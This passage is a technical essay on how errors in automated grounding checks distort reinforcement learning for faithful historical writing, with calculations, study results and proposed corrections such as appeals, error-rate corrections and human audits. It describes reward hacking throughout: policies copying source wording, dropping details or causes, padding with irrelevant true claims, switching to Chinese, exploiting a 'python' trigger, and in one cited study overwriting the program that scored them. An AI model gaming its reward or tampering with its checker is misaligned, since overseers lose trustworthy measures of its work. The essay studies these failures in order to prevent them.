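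The formula therefore predicts the direction of training well but the final result poorly. Of the 46 studies in this evidence that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Some errors of a grounding check are probably close to random. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A claim that appears in only one of the lists may pass or fail by luck.

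### Errors that depend on the wording

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the text besides its faithfulness, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, which it can't do with a random one.

Many false rejections in a grounding check are systematic. C1, C2 and C3 are all supported, but a BM25 search finds the evidence for C1 immediately, scores the evidence for C2 at zero, and needs two passages for C3. No single value of *f* describes all three. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which examines the tests used to reward programs, makes a similar objection to research on random flips. It quotes one of those studies as conceding that real checks have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

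Measurements from other fields show how uneven the errors can be. One model that checks answers without a reference, also in Gupta and Joshi's review, wrongly rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of its problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. To test VeriScore, two members of Amatya's team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were. If these claims were evenly divided between accepted and rejected, VeriScore falsely rejected about 27% of the supported claims and falsely accepted about 4% of the unsupported ones. These rates are averages over all types of claim and could be higher for paraphrased and combined claims.

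Policies learn to avoid false rejections. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which a policy solved arithmetic problems and the researchers chose which errors the check made. When the check rejected correct answers written in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese, according to Gupta and Joshi. A policy that copied the town minutes because the check rejects C2 would also be avoiding a false rejection.

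Saving time can make the check's errors more systematic. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training included a search for evidence on every claim. To reduce searching, the program stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with nearly the same meaning, which cut outside searches by about 85%. The paper acknowledges that the program could treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. In the port, "seventeen people sick" could receive the stored verdict on "eleven people sick". A verdict that was wrong by chance would also be reused for as long as it stayed in the store, so the policy could learn from the error.

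### Two faithful drafts

Even moderate error rates can have a large effect on a historical narrative. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 1% of stated claims, 10% of paraphrased claims and 30% of combined claims, and that its errors are independent. Two drafts each have 20 claims, all supported.

| | Close draft | Interpretive draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stated claims | 20 | 12 |
| Paraphrased claims | 0 | 5 |
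| Combined claims | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of passing an all-claims gate | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Expected share of claims that pass | 0.990 | 0.924 |

The chances of passing are

$$0.99^{20}=0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{12}\times0.90^{5}\times0.70^{3}=0.18$$

In a group with equal numbers of close and interpretive drafts, the average reward is 0.50. The close drafts are expected to earn 0.32 more than the average and the interpretive drafts 0.32 less. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.5, doubles them to about 0.64. Training would push the policy towards the close style on every such prompt, although neither kind of draft contains an unsupported word.

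A calculation that assumes random errors would not show this effect. The check rejects 4.3% of the claims across both drafts. If it rejected each claim with that probability, each draft would pass 42% of the time and neither style would have an advantage.

The penalty grows as copying spreads. With seven close drafts in a group of eight, the average reward is 0.74, so the remaining interpretive draft's expected reward is 0.56 below average. The three combined claims lower its chance of passing the most. Replacing them with stated claims would raise that chance from 0.18 to 0.51, while replacing the five paraphrased claims would raise it only to 0.29. The result doesn't depend on the exact rates. Even if the check rejected combined claims only as often as paraphrased ones, the interpretive draft's chance of passing would be only 0.38.

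Rewarding the share of supported claims favors close drafts over interpretive ones almost as strongly as the gate does. The two drafts differ by only 0.066 in reward, but rewards also vary much less within a group, so after division by the standard deviation the close drafts are 0.62 above average and the interpretive drafts 0.62 below. This preference would be weaker if the reward also included something that varied more, such as a quality rating.

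### When an invention earns more than an inference

Suppose the policy has room for one more claim and can write either a true combined claim or an invented one. Let *f*<sub>c</sub> be the rate at which the check rejects supported combined claims. With the rest of the draft unchanged, the invention has the better chance of passing if

$$a>1-f_c$$

Here *J* is negative, but only for this pair of claims. The check can be quite accurate overall and still rate the invented claim higher. The likelihood of this depends on how the check handles combined claims.

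| The check on combined claims | *f*<sub>c</sub> | Invention pays if *a* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The rate assumed above | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Two passages needed, and the search finds both 32% of the time | at least 0.68 | 0.32 |
| The judge scores passages one at a time and keeps the highest score | close to 1 | close to 0 |

The 32% in the second row is BM25's result on HotpotQA, and the row assumes that the judge rejects the claim if either passage is missing. The retrieving check on news answers accepted about 43% of unsupported claims, above the threshold of 0.32. The two figures come from different tests, so they show only that the condition is realistic.

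The average value of *a* may also be the wrong one to use, because a policy writes thousands of inventions and training strengthens the types that pass most often. An invented harbour master who weeps as the sick are carried off is more likely to pass than one who fights a duel, because the archive has passages about the sick.

Leaving the claim out is usually safer than including it. Under an all-claims gate, an extra claim can only lower the chance of passing, so adding it increases the expected reward only if the gain in the main reward outweighs that loss. With *a* at 0.43, an invented claim would have to make the main reward more than 2.3 times as large. Under a share reward, an extra claim increases the expected reward if it is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the draft. Both rules therefore discourage C3 if the check handles it badly, and the share reward also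 encourages trivial claims that are certain to pass.

The arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* show how a policy exploits false acceptances. With a correct check, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the check also accepted any answer that contained the trigger "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half of the time, the policy stopped exploiting it.

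A likely reason is that correct answers earned more reward than a trigger that worked half of the time. An honest interpretive draft has no such advantage if it passes only 18% of the time, so the model could learn to use even an unreliable loophole. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result from experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. Early attempts failed and the policy stopped making them, but it later succeeded, most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. False rejections may therefore make false acceptances more dangerous, though nobody seems to have tested this on prose.

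Not every systematic false acceptance has this effect. In one study, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on separate tests. The amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 training steps. A model has to produce the output that triggers the false acceptance often enough to learn from it. Invented scenes around real people meet that condition, since the untrained models in the memoir audit already wrote them in most entries.

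### Six predicted changes in the writing

If the check has the errors described so far, a policy could raise its reward in at least six ways without becoming more faithful.

| Predicted change | Why it should raise the reward | An example from the port |
|---|---|---|
| Copying source wording | Shared words help both the search and the judge | "No vessel be suffered to land persons" |
| Fewer claims | Each claim is another chance to fail | The narrative omits the burials |
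| Vaguer claims | There are fewer details to support | "A ship brought sickness" |
| Less causal explanation | Sources often leave causes unstated | The rule appears without a reason |
| Preference for well-transcribed sources | The search misses garbled passages | The narrative follows the council and ignores damaged letters |
| Real names in invented scenes | Names match genuine passages | A harbour master named in the log weeps beside the Amity |

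The evidence for these changes is uneven. In the most detailed study, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. An entailment model compared the summary with the whole article, and the more confident it was that the summary followed, the higher the reward. A second term penalised drift from the original model. The table shows the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, under a strong and a weak drift penalty.

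| | Before | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to human raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Copying score, close to the average length of copied stretches | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

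The training clearly worked, since the share of fully supported summaries doubled under the weak penalty. It also changed how the model wrote.

### Copying

After training, the summaries shared more words with the articles, and the copied stretches became slightly longer. Roit and colleagues conclude that the model did not resort to copying, which seems fair given how small the changes were. Part of the increase in shared words is probably an improvement, because a summary that leaves out an invented name shares a larger proportion of its words with the article. Word overlap rose by a similarly small amount in the medical system MedAgent-R1.

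Both studies are weak evidence about an archive, because their sources were in modern English and their judges did not depend on an outside search. Training would reward copying much more strongly in a model that writes about the port.

A result from mathematics suggests that wording can account for a large part of a reward. Researchers trained a policy with a model that scored each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, according to Gupta and Joshi. The reasoning was presumably the same, so that part of the gain came from the wording.

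### Fewer and vaguer claims

Shorter text is one of the better-documented effects. In Roit and colleagues' work, summaries became 18% shorter under the weak penalty. Their smallest model, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries half as long as the human ones, which the researchers describe as exploiting the reward. The number of claims fell by more than half in biographies written by the model trained with the contradiction gate.

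A shorter text isn't necessarily worse. Human raters judged that 78.0% of the shorter news summaries contained the important information, up from 61.6% before training. But those were one-sentence summaries with a single main point, and a history of the port is incomplete if it leaves out the burials.

Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which a summary went from rejected to accepted or, less often, the other way. In 27 of them the later version had dropped a detail, such as a time or a place, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with something broader. For example, two astronauts who "landed in Florida" became two astronauts who "returned to Earth". If the article didn't mention Florida, the change was correct. But the reward doesn't distinguish invented details from those that are just hard to confirm, so the same training would also remove a true detail that the check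 kept rejecting.

A reward that scores declining to answer too highly can teach a model to decline almost every question. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two-thirds. On 500 questions, the published model declined 93.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because the calculation excludes declined questions.

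FAITH, another of these methods, had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. The check did not cause this shortening, since the method's training examples were short answers and the biographies had already shrunk to about three words before reinforcement learning began. The result does show that a measure of precision can rank such short answers first.

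Rewarding precision doesn't always reduce the number of supported claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first version August 2025), a reward based almost entirely on precision cut the average number of claims from 45.6 to 40.1 but raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The reward was the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, which slightly favours longer answers at the same precision. An earlier training stage, which had no such term, taught the model to imitate whichever of ten answers had the highest precision, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

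### Causes, damaged pages and real names

Little is known about the other three predictions. For causal explanation, the closest evidence is one of Roit and colleagues' examples. An early summary stated that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park. The entailment model accepted a later version that left out the reason for the arrests. But that version also changed the boy's age from three to four, which may explain the different verdict.

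The argument for expecting this loss is fairly strong, because a strict judge rejects C4 but accepts the same two events without the "because". A policy that learned this would list dates and events in order and give hardly any reasons. Some of the lost explanations would be unsupported, as C4 is, but training would equally favor dropping causes that the sources establish only when read together. It isn't known how often a gate has this effect.

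The prediction about well-transcribed sources also rests on a calculation. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 2% of claims based on cleanly transcribed minutes and 15% of those based on damaged letters. If every claim must pass, a draft with 20 claims from the minutes passes 67% of the time, while a draft with ten claims from each source passes 16% of the time. Since the council's records are more likely to be printed or neatly copied than a passenger's letters, the policy would learn to write more about the council. OCR errors had only small average effects on search in the tests described earlier, so the real difference could be much smaller than this.

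The effect of transcription quality on training isn't established, but the choice of source text certainly affects what gets rewarded. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the search results had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points, and the ranking of the methods changed. Training a policy against the smaller source would push it to write only about what that source covers.

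There is better evidence that false details about real people survive training. Human raters found that 39 of 100 summaries from Roit and colleagues' best model were not fully supported. In 28 of those, the model had added a small detail, usually a name, number, place or role. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. He had in fact been an ambassador. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it had learned the same facts in training.

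The figures in the table above suggest that the remaining errors became harder for the entailment model to detect. Before training, it accepted 63.9% of summaries when only 27.3% were fully supported, so it must have accepted at least half of the unsupported ones. After training with the weak penalty, it accepted 94.7% when 56.6% were supported, so it accepted at least 88% of the unsupported ones. This share may not have risen, because it could also have been as high as 88% before training, and the raters saw only a sample. Still, a rise would be expected if training removes the errors that a check can detect and leaves the rest. In a study of checking without a reference answer, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

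This shows that a reward can leave real names in invented scenes even as a rising score makes the problem look nearly solved. It doesn't show that training increases the number of those names.

### True claims that don't answer the question

A policy can also raise the share of supported claims by adding claims that are true but useless. *Baichuan-M3* calls this dilution. The usual penalty for unsupported claims is their share of all claims, so padding lowers it, just as background facts raised the score of the port entry with the weeping harbour master.

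The paper presents dilution as a known weakness of such penalties. Its own experiment tracked a medical reasoning score and the rate of unsupported claims, neither of which shows how many padding statements the model wrote. With a fixed penalty, unsupported claims became rarer but reasoning scores fell sharply, which the researchers attribute to the opposite problem, the model becoming too cautious.

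Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give clearer evidence of irrelevant claims. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims, as a share of all claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
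| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the lowest preference scores from GPT-4o. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that few details were available, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law.

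A policy that writes about the port could do the same with quarantine laws or the construction of brigs, if the source collection covered them. Every claim would pass the check, but the narrative would contain very little about 1847. These preferences come from a language model rather than human judges, but the large fall from 50.0% to 36.9% agrees with what the researchers found in the texts.

Amatya and colleagues retrained this method, which they call FactGRPO, and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. They treat this as a sign that the policy had exploited its reward. The reward did rise with the number of irrelevant claims, which gave the policy an incentive to add them. But among the methods that wrote full-length answers, the share ranged from 36% to 46%, with FactGRPO at the low end, so this comparison doesn't show that the incentive made the problem worse.

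### Do these rewards improve factuality at all?

The same study also raises doubts about the benefits. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for making language models more factual. Three used reinforcement learning on new answers generated by the model during training, and two used fixed sets of labelled or ranked answers. They first followed each paper's procedure as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the five sets of results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and tested it on biographies, general requests for information and two sets of short questions.

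No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. On the long answers there were two exceptions, both after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's very short biographies were more precise, and FactGRPO's biographies improved from 0.325 to 0.342 on an *F*₁ score. But FactGRPO lost about 18 percentage points on one set of short questions, which the researchers connect to a change in the format of its answers.

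The reproduction is a reason for caution about published gains, but it doesn't refute them. For FactGRPO, the original paper reported that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while in the reproduction it rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. The reproduction used about a tenth of the original's training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The researchers trained each method once, on one modest-sized model. Their scores also depended on VeriScore, which seems to reject many supported claims and so could have hidden an improvement in those claims.

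The successes in medicine and news summaries suggest that a faithfulness reward can work when the judge is given the right evidence. None of these studies trained a policy to write historical narratives from an archive, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so with a faithfulness gate. The sizes of all six distortions in historical writing are therefore unknown, including the copying that the two-draft calculation predicts most strongly.

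## Correcting the check and the reward

Before correcting these distortions, a developer needs to know the check's error rate for each type of claim, because a single average hides the differences that encourage copying.

### A test set for each type of claim

One way to measure it is to write claims from source passages so that the correct verdict on each claim is known. These examples use the port archive.

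| Type | Test claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The Amity came in with eleven people sick with the fever | P1 | Accept |
| Paraphrased | An arriving ship had eleven fever cases aboard | P1 | Accept |
| Combined | The town made its landing rule six days after the Amity arrived | P1 and P2 | Accept |
| Invented | The eleven sick had caught the fever in Liverpool | None | Reject |

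The first two claims rest on the same passage, so if the check accepts one and rejects the other, the wording is probably the cause. Each invented claim should match a supported one in subject, length and style, because judges can reject a claim much more easily when the archive contains nothing about its subject.

People who can read the whole source should label every claim, because a letter elsewhere in the archive might show that the fever did start in Liverpool and so support the "invented" claim. The labellers will often disagree about claims like C4, which should go into a separate group.

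Suppose the check's true rate of false rejection for one type is 0.10. With 200 claims of that type, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{200}}\approx0.042$$

or about 4 points. That is enough to tell 10% from 30%, but it leaves a lot of doubt about an all-claims gate. A faithful narrative with 20 claims would pass 29% of the time if the rate were 0.06, and 5% of the time if it were 0.14. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. Claims from the same passage also tend to fail together, which makes the real margin wider. Pavlíček and colleagues allow for this by grouping related claims into families and resampling whole families when they estimate uncertainty.

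### What published tests measure

Several published tests cover parts of this design, though none uses an archive. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should keep them faithful, including paraphrase, synonyms, compression and double negatives. They then compared the scores from six automatic checks before and after the rewriting. The sources were science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers.

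AlignScore, one of the checks, gave court summaries much lower scores after they were paraphrased or compressed. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed, except when a rewrite used a negative to say the same thing, as in "the Amity was not free of fever". But stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, since a check that rejected everything would also be perfectly stable. MiniCheck's average score for the original, expert-written story summaries was only 0.11 out of 1 when each piece of evidence was a single sentence, and 0.19 with two more sentences on each side. The test had no invented claims and no human labels, so it can't measure how often the checks accept false claims or reject true ones.

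*Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates claims that follow from the wording of a text, including paraphrases, from claims that require further reasoning or knowledge of the world. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) gives an example from the resulting dataset in which Sophie answers a party invitation by saying she is too tired. "Sophie claims to be too tired" is explicit, and "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening" is implied. The example also includes a claim the text leaves open (the party will be outside) and one it contradicts.

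Older datasets contain few implied claims. *Entailed Between the Lines* reports that they make up 9.33% of SNLI and 3.68% of MNLI, two standard datasets for entailment models. A model could fail on every implied claim in MNLI and still score well, so a high score on MNLI is weak evidence that the model can judge C3.

*JuryProbe* (2026) tested a panel of judges that had the reference text. The panel accepted all 300 unaltered claims, but also 42 of 300 corrupted ones (14%). Those corrupted claims contained additions that were neither in the reference nor contradicted by it, like the harbour master's tears. An earlier version of the paper reported no false acceptances because the researchers had mistakenly given the check the correct labels instead of running it.

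*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) adds a test that keeps each claim but replaces its evidence with evidence from another example. A check that scores just as well after this swap can't be relying on the evidence. The paper also measures acceptance separately for supported claims, contradicted claims and claims without supporting evidence. A test on historical narratives should do the same.

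### Correcting the reward with known error rates

Once a developer has estimated the error rates, it seems natural to adjust the reward for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their *backward correction* replaces the pass-or-fail reward *R* with

$$\hat R=\frac{R-a}{1-a-f}$$

Here *a* is the rate of false acceptance and *f* the rate of false rejection, both for whole texts. Substituting the earlier formula for the expected reward under random errors, where *F* is 1 for a faithful text and 0 for an unfaithful one, gives

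$$E[\hat R\mid F]=\frac{a+(1-a-f)F-a}{1-a-f}=F$$

The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, because its average equals the reward that a perfect check would give. With *a* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.2, the reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. Faithful texts then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and unfaithful ones average 0.

However, ordinary group-relative training cancels this correction. Subtracting the group's average removes *a*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − *a* − *f*. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. Even then, the correction multiplies every difference within a group by the same amount. This increases the reward's weight relative to the drift penalty, but it doesn't change which drafts training favours.

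The *forward correction* needs only *f*. It multiplies a draft's training update by *f* if the draft passed and by *f* − 1 if it failed. The average multipliers are

$$\text{faithful: }(1-f)f+f(f-1)=0$$

$$\text{unfaithful: }af+(1-a)(f-1)=-(1-a-f)$$

Faithful drafts therefore get a multiplier of zero on average, and training makes unfaithful ones less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, this makes faithful texts more likely. With *f* at 0.2, a failure counts four times as much as a pass. If an all-claims gate rejected 88% of faithful narratives, a failure would get a multiplier of only −0.12 and a pass 0.88.

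Cai and colleagues tested this on mathematics. A simple program compared each final answer with the answer key, and a small language model called TinyV rechecked about a tenth of the rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
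| Simple program | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Simple program, with appeals to TinyV | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| The same, with the forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction scored highest for every model, beating the simple program by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But it also replaces the usual comparison within each group, so some of the gain may come from that change.

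In another experiment, the researchers added random errors to the reward, with *a* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.2. Training with the uncorrected reward lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 73.9% to 43.9% on a set of science questions it had not trained on. With either correction, the score stayed at about 74%.

### One average rate for two styles

Both corrections assume that the check is equally likely to reject any faithful text. That assumption fails in the two-draft calculation, where the close style passes with probability 0.82 and the interpretive one with probability 0.18. If *a* is 0 and each style makes up half of the drafts, the average *f* is 0.5.

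| Average reward | Close draft | Interpretive draft |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Corrected with the average rate, *f* = 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| Corrected with each style's own rate, *f* = 0.18 and 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

The average correction is unbiased for the two styles together, but it doubles the gap between them from 0.64 to 1.28. If training then divides by the group's standard deviation, the doubling cancels out and copying keeps its original advantage.

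Correcting each style by its own rate removes the advantage, but those rates are hard to measure. Measuring the rate for interpretive narratives would require confirming that, say, 200 of them are faithful and then counting how many pass. At 20 claims each, that is 4,000 claims to check. Human annotation cost $2.41 per claim in the *VeriTrail* study, so the total would be about $9,600. The margin of error would still be about 5 percentage points, so the corrected average for interpretive drafts could range from about 0.8 to 1.4 instead of being 1.

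The program must also recognise each style. A passing interpretive draft would receive a reward of 5.6 (1 divided by 0.18), compared with 1.2 for a close one. If the check sometimes accepts inventions, the policy could learn to write unfaithful narratives that look interpretive.

The rates also change as the policy learns. Suppose the policy replaces the three combined claims in a draft with stated ones, which raises the draft's chance of passing to 0.51. If the program still classes such drafts as interpretive and uses the old rate, they will earn 2.8 on average, so the correction will reward the policy for giving up its inferences.

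False acceptances may change too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own texts at the start and end of training.

Cai and colleagues tested errors that depend on format. The check wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers. Uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is encouraging, but a policy can switch to a format that the check rejects less often without making its mathematical answers worse, whereas the same kind of switch in style is a problem in a historical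 narrative.

Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that a bias remains when errors depend on style, and they suggest combining the correction with a better check. They also point to a study in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels correlated with the model's own mistakes. According to their review, no published study has tested either correction against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger.

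### Appealing against a rejection

A more direct remedy is to send rejected claims to a stronger judge, or to one that reads the whole source. If the first check has error rates *f*₁ and *a*₁, the appeal judge has *f*₂ and *a*₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

$$f=f_1f_2,\qquad a=a_1+(1-a_1)\,a_2$$

Because a claim passes if either the original check or the appeal accepts it, appeals reduce false rejections of supported claims but increase false acceptances of unsupported ones.

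An appeal can raise the false acceptance rate by more than it lowers the false rejection rate. If GPT-4 Turbo used the whole book to recheck every claim it had rejected after reading five passages, its error rates in the FABLES test on novels imply that false rejections would fall from 33% to about 2%, but false acceptances would rise from 41% to about 76%. The factor 1 − *a* − *f* would fall from 0.26 to 0.22, so the check would get slightly worse overall. A current model might do better, but a developer should measure both rates before adding an appeal.

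Appeals can still reduce the advantage of copying. If appeals overturned 80% of the false rejections of each type, the close draft in the two-draft calculation would pass 96% of the time and the interpretive draft 73%, compared with 82% and 18% without appeals.

The cost of appeals depends on how much text the judge reads. Eight drafts of 20 claims each produce 16 appeals if a tenth of the claims are rejected. At the *VeriTrail* prices, which are for 2024 models, those appeals cost about $54 per prompt if the judge reads the whole news collection and 64 cents if it reads 15 retrieved passages.

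An appeal should also give the judge something new. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests with small stores, searching again changed whether the verdict was correct in 22 cases, but in 21 of them the judge received exactly the same request both times, so those changes were due to chance. An appeal that repeats the same request after each rejection would let some unsupported claims through by chance.

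The evidence from training is mixed. Appeals alone did worse than the simple program for three of the four models in Cai and colleagues' table. Cai and colleagues appealed only about a tenth of the rejections, and TinyV overturned 23% of those in one run. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, sending every rejected answer to a small judge raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. That study didn't report how often the judge accepted wrong answers.

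Appeals can also help estimate *f* during training. Suppose the check accepts 800 of 1,000 claims, the program appeals 20 of the 200 rejections at random, and the second judge overturns five. That suggests 50 false rejections in all, so *f* is about 50/850, or 6%. Estimating *f* separately for paraphrased and combined claims would show which type the check wrongly rejects more often. But the method assumes that the second judge is right and that the 800 accepted claims are all supported. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that compares numbers, but much less so for a grounding check.

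### "Contradicted" and "not found"

The reward could also penalize claims that the sources contradict more than claims for which the search finds no evidence either way. For example, a supported claim could earn 1, a claim with no evidence found 0, and a contradicted claim −1. When the search misses P2, C2 would lose less than if every failure earned −1. But C5 would also lose less, so this change too makes false rejections less harmful by tolerating more inventions. Leaving claims with no evidence found out of the score would be worse, because a narrative with ten supported claims and ten untraceable inventions would get full marks.

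The distinction between "not found" and "contradicted" may be more useful for deciding what to do next. A program could send claims marked "not found" to another search or an appeal, and penalise contradicted claims at once. This requires a judge that can tell the two apart. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B often labelled claims "refuted" when the correct answer was "not enough information". If the judge makes this error, a true claim could get the heaviest penalty because the search missed the passage that supports it.

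### Citing passages and marking inferences

When the policy cites its sources, the judge can read them without searching, as in the medical system MedAgent-R1. For history, the policy could also mark which claims are inferences, such as a cautious version of C4 based on P1 and P2. The judge would check that both passages support the facts used, then decide whether the inference is reasonable and the wording cautious enough. The judge should read all the cited passages together so that C3 can pass.

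Marking inferences should prevent many false rejections, but it gives the policy a new way to get inventions accepted. The policy could write that the harbour master "must have been moved" by the sight of the sick, and mark this as an inference from P1. The judge then has to decide what P1 makes likely, which is harder than deciding what it states.

Rewarding marked inferences less would discourage this, but it would also restore the advantage of copying, since C3 would score lower than C1. It seems better to reward both equally and require the model to cite the passages each inference rests on. No training experiment seems to have tested this on historical writing. Even if it didn't improve the reward, readers could see which parts of a narrative are the model's own reasoning.

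### Training the check to find the right evidence

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the check itself instead of the writer. Their model can search up to three times before it labels a claim "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and lists its evidence. It earns

$$R=R_{\text{label}}\cdot w+R_{\text{evidence}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The label reward is 2 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, and the format reward is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The evidence reward is the number of correct passages cited, divided by the number of passages that are either cited or correct. The weight *w* is 1 if the model cited all the correct passages, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims whose correct label is "not enough information", *w* is always 1.

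For C3, the correct passages are P3 and P4. A model that labels the claim correctly and cites both earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If it also cites P1, the evidence reward falls to 2/3 and the total to 3.67. If it cites only P4, *w* is 0, so the correct label earns nothing and the total is 1.5. The reward therefore gives the model little for guessing that burials rose when it has evidence from only one year.

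The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last two columns require the right evidence as well as the right label, except for claims that lack sufficient evidence.

| Test set | Label correct, before | After | Label and evidence correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6% | 61.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 31.7% |
| FEVER | 62.8% | 69.6% | 19.0% | 49.1% |
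| SciFACT | 54.4% | 63.4% | 22.8% | 38.8% |
| HOVER | 62.3% | 63.7% | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Training improved every score, and the evidence reward seems to have mattered, because without it the model's choice of evidence improved for about 40 steps and then got worse. But label accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on HOVER, which may be the best guide to C3 because its claims require evidence from two to four Wikipedia pages and the model didn't train on it. The researchers also kept only claims for which GPT-4o chose exactly the right label and evidence, so their data probably lacked the hardest claims.

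This approach needs a list of correct passages for every training claim, which a test set built from an archive would provide. But an incomplete list creates a new error. If a doctor's diary also recorded the eleven sick but the list contained only P1, a model that cited the diary would lose most of its reward even though its verdict was well supported.

He and colleagues also found that the model's "support" and "refute" verdicts were more often wrong when its confidence was low, so a program could send those for review. For "not enough information" verdicts, higher confidence didn't reliably mean higher accuracy, so choosing which rejected claims to appeal by random sample is safer than choosing by confidence.

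### Human audits during training

People can catch errors that both the check and the appeal judge make. At regular points in training, historians could read a random sample of rejected claims, search the archive for support, and record whether the search or the judge caused the error. At $2.41 per claim, 200 claims would cost about $480, though reading old handwriting would probably cost much more.

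Developers should also audit accepted claims. If they see only false rejections, each repair is likely to make the check more lenient. They also need samples of both accepted and rejected claims to calculate the error rates. Suppose a check accepts 9,000 of 10,000 claims, and the audit finds that 97% of acceptances and 65% of rejections are correct, as in the hand-labelled test of VeriScore. Then *f* is about 4% and *a* about 29%, almost the reverse of the earlier estimate for an even split between acceptances and rejections.

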